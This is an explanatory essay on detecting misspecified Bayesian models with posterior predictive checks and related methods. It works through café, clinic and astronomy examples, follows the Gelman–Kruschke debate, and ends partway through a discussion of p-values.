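# Posterior predictive checks and auxiliary predictions as tests of whether a model has failed

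## What it means for a model to be misspecified

A statistical model uses probability to describe how data could have arisen. Epidemiologists fit such models to case counts to forecast an outbreak, and economists fit them to purchases to work out what buyers want. A model can fit its data closely and produce estimates with little uncertainty, yet still be wrong about what its users need to know. Posterior predictive checks and auxiliary predictions are two ways to detect such errors. In a posterior predictive check, an analyst simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the observed data. An auxiliary prediction is something the model implies about a phenomenon that was not used to fit it, which an analyst can test by observing that phenomenon. Both methods draw on Bayesian statistics, which uses probability to express uncertainty about unknown quantities as well as variation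 in data.

### The parts of a Bayesian model

Suppose a café customer orders either tea or coffee every day. A simple model of her orders has one parameter, θ, the probability that she orders tea. It assumes that θ is the same every day and that each day's order is independent of the others. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 gives a probability distribution for her orders. The model consists of all these distributions together with a prior distribution, p(θ), which spreads probability over the values of θ before any data come in. A flat prior, for instance, favours no value over another. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, count the prior as part of the model because it is another assumption that data can contradict.

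Suppose she orders tea on 7 days out of 10. The likelihood, p(data | θ), is the probability of those data for a given θ, which for her particular sequence of orders is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) p(θ) / p(data)

The result is the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each value of θ given the data. Dividing by p(data), the likelihood averaged over the prior, makes the posterior add up to 1. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, derive the general answer for counts of this kind. With a flat prior and 7 teas in 10 days, the posterior is a hump with a mean of 8/12, or about 0.67, and a standard deviation of 0.13.

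The fitted model also has consequences for data that nobody has seen yet. The posterior predictive distribution collects them:

p(new | data) = ∫ p(new | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The posterior predictive probability of new data is the average of their probabilities under each value of θ, weighted by the posterior probability of that value. This assumes that the new data are independent of the old data once θ is known. The probability of tea tomorrow is again 0.67. For the next ten days, the model predicts 6.7 teas on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Fixing θ at 0.67 would give a standard deviation of 1.5, which is too small because it leaves out the uncertainty about θ. A set of ten orders drawn at random from the posterior predictive distribution is a replicated data set, and posterior predictive checks compare many such sets with the real one.

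Many models also contain latent variables, quantities that analysts infer rather than observe. A more detailed model of the customer might assign each drink a utility for her on each day and predict that she orders the drink with the higher utility. The orders are the data and the utilities are latent, and a model can predict the orders well while getting the utilities wrong.

### Misspecification is not overfitting

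A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, and misspecified if no setting does. The café model is misspecified if the customer drinks tea all winter and coffee all summer, since no single θ with independent days produces such long runs. Misspecification in this strict sense is normal. Gelman and Shalizi write that every model in use in the social sciences is false, and that a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject it. By their account, the damage ranges from none to profound, depending on how the model is wrong and what its users want to learn from it.

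People often confuse misspecification with overfitting, which happens when a model has too many adjustable parameters for the amount of data and so fits the noise. David Freedman demonstrated overfitting in 1983, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) repeats the demonstration. The simulation fits a regression with 50 coefficients to 100 observations, using explanatory variables unrelated to the outcome. Over 1,000 runs, the regression appears to explain about half of the outcome's variation. The expected share is (50 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 49/99. With 10,000 observations and the same 50 coefficients, it would be 49/9,999, less than half of one per cent. More data therefore fixes overfitting, as long as the model does not grow with the data.

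A straight line fitted to a curve is the standard example of misspecification. In an example from *Linear Model and Extensions*, the outcome y equals x² plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst fits the line that minimises the average squared error. The slope of this line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. If the x values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the slope is (1/12)/(1/12) = 1, and the best line is y = −1/6 + x. If they are spread evenly from −1 to 0, the best line is y = −1/6 − x. If they are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best line is flat, at y = 1/3.

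If one research team fits the line to a million observations from the right-hand interval and another fits it to a million from the left, the first will report a slope of 1 and the second a slope of −1, each with a standard error of about 0.0035. Neither team has overfitted, since each estimated only two coefficients from a million points. Yet at x = −1 the first team's line predicts about −1.17, where the true average is 1. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt calls this mis-specification error and says it arises because the best-performing setting of the model differs from one situation to another. Larger samples would not resolve the teams' disagreement, because there is no single true slope to estimate.

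*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the best-fitting line changes with the distribution of x if and only if the true relationship is not a straight line. Two studies of such a relationship can therefore use the same variables and fit the same model correctly, yet get contradictory coefficients because their x values are distributed differently.

Buja and colleagues point out that misspecification depends on the range of the data, because approximations work better over narrow ranges. On the interval from 0 to 1, the line never misses the curve by more than 1/6, and the misfit adds only 1/180 to a noise variance of 1, which is too small to notice with a few hundred observations. On the interval from −1 to 1, the misfit adds sixteen times as much. A good fit on a narrow range is therefore weak evidence that the model will work elsewhere.

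### Why updating does not reveal the problem

Bayesian updating does not by itself reveal that a model is misspecified, because it only moves probability among the parameter values that the model already contains. Suppose the café customer orders tea seven days in a row and then coffee for three. That pattern casts some doubt on the assumption that her choices on different days are independent. But the posterior for θ is the same as if the seven teas and three coffees had come in any other sequence, because under the model only the number of teas bears on θ.

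For a more extreme example, suppose a cruder model allows θ only two values, 0.3 and 0.8, with equal prior probability, and the customer orders tea on 50 days out of 100. Both values fit badly, but the posterior odds are (0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰ to (0.8 × 0.2)⁵⁰, or about 800,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3. An analyst who looked only at the posterior would report near-certainty in a value far from the observed rate of 0.5. If θ were 0.3, the probability of exactly 50 teas in 100 days would be about 1 in 77,000. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit because Bayes' theorem rescales the probabilities of the two values to add up to 1, so they reflect only how well the values fit relative to each other.

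The rule behind the example uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If q is the distribution that really generates the data, the divergence from q to the model at a given θ is

D(θ) = ∫ q(y) log [ q(y) / p(y | θ) ] dy

D is the average, over data from the real process, of the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the model. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a customer who really orders tea half the time, D is 0.087 at θ = 0.3 and 0.223 at θ = 0.8. Each day's order shifts the log odds towards 0.3 by an average of 0.136, the difference between these two values. A hundred days shift them by 13.6, and e^13.6 is about 800,000, the figure in the last paragraph.

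In general, with n observations, the posterior probability of a parameter value θ shrinks roughly like exp{−n(D(θ) − D*)}, where D(θ) is the value's divergence from the true distribution and D* is the smallest divergence in the model, so the probability of every value except the closest falls exponentially. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version of this for very flexible models, roughly on the conditions that the prior puts enough probability near the closest point and the model is not too rich. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which prior probability near the closest distribution is not enough for the posterior to concentrate there.

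The closest value in this sense can be a good one. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian regression that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the true curve. But the closest value is useless in the straight-line example, where the posterior for the slope would tighten around 1 or −1 depending on the sample. Gelman and Shalizi add that the closest value need not be near the true values of the parameters of scientific interest, or even give the best predictions.

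There may also be no single closest value. If the two candidates are instead 0.3 and 0.7, they are equally far from the customer's true rate of one half. The posterior odds then depend only on the surplus of teas over coffees, and each extra tea multiplies the odds in favor of θ = 0.7 by 7/3. A surplus of six, which is unremarkable after 100 days, gives odds of about 160 to 1 for 0.7, and a deficit of six gives the same odds for 0.3. As the surplus rises and falls, the posterior keeps moving between near-certainty in 0.7 and near-certainty in 0.3, both of which are wrong, however long the data run.

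Making the model bigger helps only with alternatives that somebody thought to include. If the model contains a quadratic as well as the straight line, updating will find the quadratic quickly, which is a good reason to use flexible models. But Gelman and Shalizi report that however many specifications they come up with, there are always others they had not thought of. Adding a catch-all hypothesis for "none of the above" does not help much, because updating its probability requires the probability of the data under a hypothesis that nobody has spelled out. Comparing several complete models by their posterior probabilities has the same limit, because the best of several bad models can still end with a probability close to 1.

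### Failed computation and changed conditions

Bad predictions do not always mean a bad model, because the method used to approximate the posterior can fail by itself. In *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?*, Bürkner, Scholz and Radev (2023) object that the term "Bayesian model" covers too many things, and they separate the assumed probability distribution, the data, and the method that approximates the posterior. Only simple models have a posterior with a neat formula. For the rest, analysts commonly use Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a computer steps from one parameter value to the next so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

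If a sampler stops before it has converged, its output reflects where it started. A sampler that began near θ = 0.05 and stopped early would simulate a café customer who hardly ever drinks tea. The simulated orders would look nothing like the real 7 in 10, and the analyst would blame a model that may be sound. To guard against this, analysts usually start several runs from widely separated points and see whether they agree. If the runs disagree, there is no posterior to check yet. Agreement suggests that the computation worked, but it isn't evidence that the model is right.

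Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data the model is later applied to. For example, a model might describe a customer's orders correctly until her doctor tells her to give up coffee. The model would then fail, but no check on her earlier orders could have exposed a fault, because the model was correct when she placed them.

Shift and misspecification interact. When only the inputs move, say from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, the right quadratic predicts as well as before, but the straight line goes badly wrong. When the relationship itself changes, as with the doctor's advice, every model fitted to the old data becomes less accurate. Refitting on recent data fixes that problem. It also appears to fix the straight line, but the line will go wrong again when the inputs next move.

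If the posterior cannot show that a model is misspecified, the evidence has to come from comparing the fitted model directly with the world. Gelman and Shalizi recommend this, and two of the questions they ask about a fitted model define the methods described here: whether data simulated from the model look like the real data, and whether the model's other implications, about things not used to fit it, are true.

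## How a posterior predictive check works

If a model describes how data arose, data simulated from the fitted model should resemble the real data. A posterior predictive check tests this by simulating many data sets and comparing them with the observed one. Covington and Miller (2025) call such checks the most commonly used technique for criticising Bayesian models. They also require little extra work, since an analyst who has fitted a model by simulation already has most of what the check needs.

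### The procedure

Write y for the observed data, θ for the parameters and T for the test quantity, a number computed from a data set, such as its mean or its largest value. The check has five steps:

1. Fit the model and make sure that the computation has converged.
2. Draw a value of θ at random from the posterior distribution.
3. Simulate a replicated data set, yʳᵉᵖ, from the model with θ at that value.
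4. Compute T(yʳᵉᵖ).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times, and see where T(y) falls among the simulated values.

*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) describes a replicated data set as the data that would appear if someone repeated the experiment tomorrow with the same model and the same unknown θ. This is why step 2 draws a new θ for each data set but keeps it fixed within the data set. The analyst has to decide what else stays the same, which usually includes the sample size and, in a regression, the inputs.

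The posterior predictive p-value says where the observed value falls:

p = Pr[ T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y ] = ∫ Pr[ T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | θ ] p(θ | y) dθ

The probability inside the integral is the classical p-value for a known θ. Because θ is unknown, the integral averages this p-value over the posterior. In practice, the estimate of p is the share of replicated data sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

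A value near 0 means that T is higher in the real data than in almost all the replicated data, and a value near 1 means that it is lower. Both are signs of misfit. Software differs on which tail to report. ArviZ's *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, the guide to a Python package for examining Bayesian models, uses the probability that the simulated value is at most the observed one, so its 0.99 is roughly 0.01 under the definition above. p is not the probability that the model is true under either definition, and it is generally not uniformly distributed even when the model is correct.

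### A worked example

Suppose a clinic records the number of missed appointments on each of 50 days. The counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 10, and on five days nobody misses an appointment. An analyst fits a Poisson model, the standard model for events that happen independently at a constant rate. The model has one parameter, the daily rate λ, which is both the mean and the variance of the counts.

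The analyst uses a Gamma(2, 0.5) prior, which covers the positive numbers. A Gamma(a, b) distribution has mean a/b and variance a/b², so this prior has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.8. Its density is proportional to λ e^(−0.5λ). The 50 counts add up to 200, so the likelihood is proportional to λ²⁰⁰ e^(−50λ). The posterior is proportional to the product of the two, λ²⁰¹ e^(−50.5λ), so it is a Gamma(202, 50.5) distribution, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.28.

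To make one replicated data set, the analyst draws a rate from this posterior, say 4.2, and simulates 50 Poisson counts with that rate. The next data set might use a rate of 3.8. For this model it is also possible to work out the results without simulation:

| Test quantity | Observed | Replicated data: mean (standard deviation) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean count | 4.0 | 4.0 (0.4) | 0.50 |
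| Variance divided by mean | 2.5 | 1.0 (0.2) | below 0.000001 |
| Days with no missed appointments | 5 | 0.95 (1.0) | 0.004 |

The mean was bound to pass because the analyst fitted λ to it. The variance-to-mean ratio fails badly. Under the Poisson model, this ratio multiplied by 49 (the number of days minus one) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 49 degrees of freedom. The observed value is 49 × 2.5 = 122.5, and the approximation gives a probability of about 3 in 100 million for a value at least that large. The approximation is rough this far into the tail, but the exact probability is still below one in a million. A simulation would estimate the probability as zero, since the highest ratio among 4,000 replicated data sets would probably be below 2.

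The number of days with no missed appointments shows why the check averages over the posterior. If the rate is exactly 4, the probability of such a day is e⁻⁴, or 0.018, and the probability of five or more in 50 days is 0.002. But the rate might be 3.6, which would make these days more common. Averaging over the posterior raises the probability of five or more to 0.004, including 0.003 for exactly five. About 17 of 4,000 replicated data sets, give or take four, would have five or more such days, which is enough for a usable estimate.

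Both failures probably occur because the rate of missed appointments varies from day to day. If the rate follows a gamma distribution, the counts have a negative binomial distribution, whose variance exceeds its mean. With mean 4 and variance 10, a negative binomial gives each day a probability of 0.087 of having no missed appointments, or an expected 4.3 such days in 50, close to the five observed.

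*Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the documentation for the Bayesian modelling language Stan, has a similar example in which the right answer is known. The counts come from a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5, but the fitted model is Poisson. The p-value is 0.49 for the mean and zero for the standard deviation.

### Simulating from the prior instead

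Gelman and colleagues credit Irwin Guttman with introducing posterior predictive checks in a 1967 paper on using the idea of a future observation to test goodness of fit. A different version became better known first. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), George Box proposed comparing the data with the predictions the model makes before it is fitted to any data.

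Box started from the fact that the joint distribution of data and parameters splits into two factors:

p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) p(y)

Box used the first factor, the posterior, for estimation. Because the posterior cannot show whether the model is adequate, he used the second factor, the prior predictive distribution p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ, to criticize the model. His check adds up the prior predictive probabilities of all data sets that are no more probable than the observed one. A small total means the data are surprising under the model.

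*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example of ten trials with a prior for the success rate that has a mean of 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials. If three trials succeed, the outcomes no more probable than three successes have a total probability of 0.49, so the result gives no reason to doubt the model. Eight successes would give a total of 0.001, which would cast doubt on either the prior or the assumption of independent trials with a constant success rate, but the check would not show which.

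Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, formally defined the posterior version. He thought applied Bayesians needed more tools than Bayes' theorem, including calculations of how often something would happen in repeated studies. His simulation differs from Box's in only one step. It draws θ from the posterior instead of the prior, so the check conditions on the observed data as well as the model.

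That step can reverse the result. If the analyst at the clinic draws λ from the Gamma(2, 0.5) prior, replicated data sets have 5.6 zero days on average, and the p-value for five zero days is 0.34 instead of 0.004. The prior allows rates well below 1, at which most days have no missed appointments. Such rates are incompatible with a mean of 4, but the prior predictive check on zeros does not use the observed mean. The model fails the variance-to-mean check under either version, because the ratio's distribution depends little on λ.

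A prior predictive check can also find a fault in a model that passes the posterior predictive check. Gelman and colleagues consider 100 observations, modeled as normal with unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The prior for the mean is flat between −100,000 and 100,000. The observations average 5.1, and the largest in absolute value is 8.1. In the posterior check, 149 of 1,000 replicated data sets have a larger maximum absolute value, so p is about 0.15. In the prior check, nearly every replicated data set has a maximum in the thousands, and p is close to 1. The fault in the prior is real, since nobody believed that the mean was likely to be 50,000, but it is harmless here because the data almost entirely determine the posterior. Gelman and colleagues explain that the posterior check treats the prior as "an outmoded first guess", while the prior check treats it as the true distribution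 of θ in a population.

Prior predictive checks have two further limits. They are impossible with an improper prior, such as one that is flat over all the real numbers, because you can't draw from a distribution whose total probability is infinite. They also stay sensitive to the prior even when there are enough data to make it irrelevant to the estimates. Posterior predictive checks can still catch a bad prior if it is strong enough to pull the estimates away from the data. When Gelman and colleagues checked a model that divided 93 infants into two types of temperament, weak priors made little difference to the p-values, but a strong prior that specified the wrong two types gave a p-value of practically zero.

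Analysts now often use prior predictive simulation before fitting to see what their priors imply. Stan's documentation gives the example of a Gamma(0.5, 0.00001) prior on the number of goals a football team scores in a match. This prior, which looks uninformative, has a mean of 50,000 goals, and 19 of the first 20 simulated matches have a margin of more than 100 goals. Yet if the analyst at the clinic used this prior for the missed appointments, the posterior mean of λ would be 4.01, and the posterior predictive check would give almost the same result as before.

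### Test quantities that depend on the parameters

So far T has been a function of the data alone. Meng, in *Posterior Predictive p-Values* (1994), let it depend on the parameters too, for testing parameter values within a model. Gelman, Meng and Stern extended this to checks of whole models in 1996. They call such a quantity a discrepancy, and its p-value is

p = Pr[ T(yʳᵉᵖ, θ) ≥ T(y, θ) | y ]

where θ and yʳᵉᵖ both vary according to the fitted model. The value of T(y, θ) in the real data is now unknown, because θ is unknown, but the probability is still well defined. A common discrepancy is the chi-squared one, which adds up the squared distances between the observations and their expected values, each divided by its variance:

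X²(y, θ) = Σ (yᵢ − E[yᵢ | θ])² / Var(yᵢ | θ)

Brain scans showed the need for this. In positron emission tomography, a patient receives a radioactive tracer, and a ring of detectors around the head counts gamma rays. A computer then reconstructs an image of where the tracer went. Gelman and colleagues describe a scan with counts in 22,464 bins. Their model treats the counts as Poisson, with means that depend on the image, and requires that no part of the image be negative. The best-fitting image had a chi-squared misfit of about 30,000, far above the 23,000 or so that Poisson noise could explain, so the model had clearly failed.

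Suppose, though, that someone improves the model and the misfit falls to 22,000 or 20,000. Fitting an image to the data lowers the misfit, so even 20,000 might be too high. In an ordinary linear model with k parameters, we correct for this by comparing the misfit with a chi-squared distribution that has k fewer degrees of freedom. But a continuous image that cannot be negative has no obvious number of parameters to subtract. The distribution of the misfit depends on the unknown image, so the classical test has no fixed distribution to compare the misfit with.

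Rubin's version provides a standard, since it averages over the posterior. But if T is the misfit of the best-fitting image, the computer has to find a new best-fitting image for every replicated data set, which can be slow. A discrepancy requires no refitting, because each draw of θ has its own expected values and the computer only has to calculate the misfit between those values and the real and replicated data. The discrepancy also measures how far the data are from the model itself, while the older quantity measures how far they are from the model's best fit. Even so, various journals rejected the paper before *Statistica Sinica* published it, as Gelman recalls in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014).

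In the clinic example, the misfit of the real data for a given λ is [490 + 50(4 − λ)²]/λ, because the squared distances of the counts from their mean add up to 49 × 10. Across the middle 95% of the posterior, this misfit falls from about 145 at the lowest rates to 111 at the highest. The misfit of the replicated data averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 11. The analyst can plot each draw as a point, with the real misfit on the horizontal axis and the replicated misfit on the vertical axis. The p-value is the share of points on or above the diagonal, and here practically every point lies far below it.

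Discrepancies can be less sensitive than best-fit statistics. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a linear model with 200 parameters, 250 observations and a best-fit misfit of 80. In the classical test, the expected misfit is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so 80 is three standard deviations too high. With the discrepancy, the comparison distribution still has a mean of 50, but its standard deviation is 30, so 80 is unremarkable. They defend the less severe result because an excess of 30 is small for 250 observations and may not affect any practical conclusion. Someone who wants to know whether the model is exactly right would prefer the classical test.

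### Graphical checks

A p-value reduces the comparison to one number. Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the data whenever possible, because a plot shows how large a misfit is and may reveal one that nobody thought to test for.

One of their examples uses deaths among holders of a certain insurance policy aged 35 to 64. The model assumes that the death rate rises faster and faster with age. The chi-squared discrepancy gives a p-value of 6.3%, so the model would pass at the usual 5% threshold. But when they plotted nine replicated data sets with the real one, most of the replicated death rates at the oldest ages were higher than the real ones. In the real data, there were 16 deaths among 853 policyholders at age 61, but only 6 among 693 at age 63. They suggest that the insurer had turned away older people in poor health. If so, the assumption could hold for the general population but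 not for the insurer's customers.

Stan's documentation recommends a line-up, which places a histogram of the real data among histograms of eight replicated data sets. If the real one is easy to pick out, the model fails to reproduce some feature of the data. In the clinic's line-up, the real histogram would have a bar of height five at zero, where most of the others would have a bar of height one or no bar. If the negative binomial is right, the real data would also tend to include about three days with ten or more missed appointments, while the expected number under the Poisson model is less than one.

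For larger samples, analysts often draw the real data as one dark curve over many pale curves of replicated data. Cumulative curves, which show the share of observations below each value, are easier to read when many narrow distributions overlap. For counts, a rootogram plots the observed and predicted frequency of each count on a square-root scale so that rare counts stay visible. ArviZ's guide uses one to check a Poisson model of how many unattached male horseshoe crabs gather around nesting pairs. The model predicts too few zeros, too many counts from 1 to 4 and too few of most counts from 6 up, a pattern typical of data that vary more than a Poisson model allows. A second model, with a separate component for the zeros, matches the zeros exactly and fits the other counts better.

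Two people looking at the same plot may disagree about whether the real data stand out. Inspecting plots is also impractical for anyone who has to check thousands of models. According to Stan's documentation, p-values are easy to automate in that situation.

### Replicating the same groups or new ones

Many data sets are grouped, such as patients by hospital or pupils by school. A hierarchical model gives each group its own parameter and assumes that these parameters come from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates at the same time. The analyst can simulate replicated data from such a model in more than one way, and the results of the check can differ depending on which way is used.

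Suppose the analyst now has long records from 40 clinics. In 39 of them, the average number of missed appointments per day is around 4, with a standard deviation of 1 between clinics. In the last clinic, the average is 12. The model assumes that clinic rates are normally distributed, and the fitted distribution has a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. The test quantity is the highest clinic average.

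The analyst replicates the same clinics by drawing all 40 rates from the posterior and simulating new days for each. The unusual clinic has a long record, so its rate is close to 12 in every draw. The replicated data also have one clinic with an average near 12, and the p-value is about 0.5.

To replicate new clinics, the analyst draws only the mean and standard deviation of the common distribution from the posterior, uses them to generate 40 new rates, and then simulates the counts. An average of 12 or more now appears in fewer than one simulated data set in a thousand, so the model fails this check. Gelman and colleagues call this a mixed predictive check because it takes the common distribution from the posterior, like Rubin's check, but generates new individual groups, like Box's.

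Same-clinic replication tests the model of day-to-day variation within clinics, and new-clinic replication also tests the assumption about how clinics differ. The choice depends on what the model is for. Blei (2011), in *Posterior Predictive Checks*, quotes Rubin's example of a drug study where the researchers may care about the fit for the drugs they studied but not for new drugs from the same population. Similarly, a health service that wants to staff its 40 existing clinics needs the model to fit those clinics. If it is about to open another, it also needs the common distribution to be right.

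New-group replication has little power when there are few groups. With ten clinics instead of 40, and one still at 12, the outlier would widen the fitted distribution so much that the p-value would be around 0.1.

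## Choosing what to compare, and what a failed check shows

A posterior predictive check can detect a fault only if the fault affects the test quantity. An analyst who had checked only the mean of the clinic's missed appointments, and not the variance-to-mean ratio, would have kept the Poisson model.

### Quantities the model is fitted to match

The mean passed because it is a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about the model's parameters. Two data sets of the same size with the same sufficient statistic give the same posterior. Suppose all 200 missed appointments had fallen on a single day, with none on the other 49. The posterior for λ would be the same, and so would the p-value for the mean.

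A check on the mean can still expose a prior strong enough to distort the estimates, but it can't test the Poisson assumption. The variance-to-mean ratio can be used to test that assumption because it should be about 1 under the model whatever λ is, so adjusting λ can't raise it to 2.5.

*When models fail* (Romero-Shaw, Thrane and Lasky, 2022), a guide to model checking for astronomers, uses the example of Anscombe's Quartet (1973), four sets of 11 points with nearly identical means, variances and correlations, and the same best-fitting line, y = 3 + 0.5x. These summaries are sufficient for a straight-line model with normal noise, so all four sets give practically the same posterior. But when the sets are plotted, one follows a curve, another has a single outlier that skews the correlation, and a third appears to show a relationship only because of a single point.

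Gelman and Shalizi describe a case from research on social networks. Some fitted models reproduced the observed sufficient statistics on average, but the networks they generated fell into two groups, both very different from the real network. The averages matched only because the observed values lay between those of the two groups.

Many test quantities partly measure features of the data that the parameters already fit. Berkhof, van Mechelen and Gelman (2004), in *Enhancing the performance of a posterior predictive check*, work through a simple normal model in which the p-value moves towards 0.5 as this overlap grows, whatever the data. One remedy they discuss is to subtract the part of the test quantity that the fit already determines.

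Suppose the clinic's first 40 days average 3.5 missed appointments and the last ten average 6. If the test quantity is the average of the first 40 days, about one replicated data set in eight has a value as low as 3.5, so the model passes. This is weak evidence for the model, because those 40 days supplied most of the data for estimating λ. The analyst could instead use the 40-day average minus the overall mean, which has an expected value of zero for any λ. Fewer than one replicated data set in a thousand has a gap as large as the real one, so the model fails this check.

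### Test quantities in gravitational-wave astronomy

Gelman and Shalizi recommend that the analyst start from the conclusions that matter, think of an error that would spoil one of them, and choose a test quantity that is sensitive to that error. The astronomers' guide illustrates this approach in a field where almost every result depends on a Bayesian model.

Merging black holes send out gravitational waves, which detectors on Earth record as a faint signal in noise. Astronomers fit a model with about 15 parameters, including the masses and spins of the black holes, to each signal. They then use many events to estimate how masses and spins are distributed across the population. Romero-Shaw and colleagues distinguish a wrong likelihood, which misdescribes the signal or the noise in a single recording, from a wrong prior, which misdescribes the population the events come from.

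To check the likelihood, the guide recommends examining the residuals. The analyst subtracts the fitted signal from the recording and divides the remainder by the expected noise level at each frequency. If the model is right, the results should look like draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Fifteen parameters can't fit every wiggle in a long recording, so a wrong signal shape tends to show up in the residuals. In one of the guide's simulations, it appears as a peak at certain frequencies that is much harder to see when the same residuals are plotted over time.

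Checking the prior requires a quantity that describes the population. In another simulation, Romero-Shaw and colleagues generate 1,000 events from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. They fit a normal population whose mean and width are unknown. Because the fit adjusts both, neither would make a useful test quantity, so they compare shapes instead. They measure the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the model.

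Standard tables give p-values for this gap, but only for a model with no fitted parameters. Fitting brings the curves closer together, so an analyst who used the tables would reject the model too rarely. The guide therefore simulates 100 gaps from the fitted model to see how large they are when the model is correct. The p-value for the real gap is 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence against the normal shape.

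Identifying the cause of a failure is harder. The guide also simulates heavy-tailed noise from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and checks it against a normal model with a standard deviation of 1. A histogram of the noise looks roughly right except in the tails, while the misfit is obvious when the noise is broken down by frequency. But each frequency value is a weighted sum of noise values from many different times, and such sums are close to normal even when the individual values are not. The misfit by frequency therefore probably comes mostly from the variance, which is 5/3 for this t distribution and 1 in the model. Normal noise with a larger variance than the model assumes would fail in much the same way.

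### Kruschke's case for expanding the model

In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, a comment on Gelman and Shalizi's paper, Kruschke (2013) uses this ambiguity in an argument against posterior predictive p-values. Both sides accept his premise that analysts know in advance that their models are false, so a small p-value confirms something they already believed. Gelman (2014) likewise says that model checking aims to find a model's problems and improve it, whereas researchers who test a null hypothesis usually hope to reject it.

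Kruschke's next premise is that the result of a check depends on which test quantity the analyst chooses. He generated 50 points from a quadratic curve with heavy-tailed noise and fitted a straight line with normal noise. The plotted points appeared to curve upward. To measure this curvature, he added up how far the leftmost and rightmost points lay above the line and subtracted the same distances for the two middle points. The result averaged 7.5 in the original data, but 95% of the replicated values lay between −12.4 and 12.5. The p-value was 0.116, so the check did not reject the straight-line model, even though it was wrong.

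He then looked for faults in a model of the correct form, with a quadratic term and heavy-tailed noise. The outliers seemed to twist anticlockwise around the middle of the plot, so he invented a quantity to measure this "torsion". This time the p-value was 0.032, and by the usual standard he would have had to reject the model that had generated the data.

Kruschke's last premise is that even a justified rejection doesn't identify the cause, because many different structures could produce the same value of the test quantity. An expanded model, by contrast, has to state the suspected structure explicitly. When he estimated the quadratic model, the coefficient of the squared term was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which is clear evidence of a curve. He concludes that analysts should look at plots of the fitted model, then write down and estimate an expanded model that includes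 any pattern they notice, after which the p-value is unnecessary.

The curvature example is weaker than it looks because Kruschke's quantity used only four of the 50 points, and the outliers had inflated the straight-line model's estimate of the noise. A check that fitted a quadratic to each replicated data set would have used all the points and probably detected the curve. The torsion example shows a real danger, since anyone who searches a plot for long enough will find something odd. With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, a correct model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The astronomers' guide recommends choosing the tests before looking at the data when possible.

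Estimating an expanded model doesn't always identify the cause either. The clinic's analyst could replace the Poisson model with the negative binomial and estimate how far the variance exceeds the mean. But the extra variation might come from a rate that changes from day to day or from families who miss appointments together. A Poisson number of groups can also give negative binomial totals if the group sizes follow a suitable distribution, so the expanded model would fit equally well in both cases. The clinic would have to look at who missed appointments to find out which explanation is right.

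### What the check is still needed for

Gelman and Shalizi's original paper contains an answer to Kruschke, which is that an analyst needs some kind of check to learn that the model needs expanding at all. Their example is a study of what happens when American states redraw their legislative districts. The outcome was partisan bias, a measure of how far a legislature over-represented one party. The researchers made the usual assumption that redistricting shifted this bias by a constant amount. If they were right, a plot of bias after an election against bias before it would show two parallel lines, one for states that had redrawn their districts and one for states that had not.

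When the researchers plotted the data, the lines were not parallel. In states that had not redrawn their districts, the old bias largely persisted, so the line for those states was much steeper. Redistricting mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favored. A model with different slopes could express this, but they did not think of fitting one until they saw from the plot that the first model was wrong.

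Kruschke could accept this example, since he also wants analysts to look at plots. Both sides agree that the analyst should compare simulated data with real data and then improve the model, but they differ mainly over whether to put a number on the comparison. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, concede that Kruschke may be right that the comparison itself could be Bayesian. They object to his view that the analysis should penalize complex models. If a simple model does better than a complex one, they would rather find out why and build a different complex model that accounts for the reason.

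They also admit that, although they want to act on misfits that matter in practice, they have no rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough, and they still end up looking at p-values or plots that serve the same purpose. Kruschke's approach helps because an estimated coefficient shows how large the misfit is. A p-value is more useful earlier, when the analyst has many assumptions to screen and no specific alternative to most of them.

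### Probabilities of data that never occurred

Another objection to p-values is that they depend on the probabilities of data that nobody observed. For example, the clinic's p-value for days without a missed appointment included the probabilities of six, seven and more such days, although there were only five. Bayes' theorem updates the prior using only the probability of the observed data. It seems odd to judge a model by its predictions about outcomes that did not happen.

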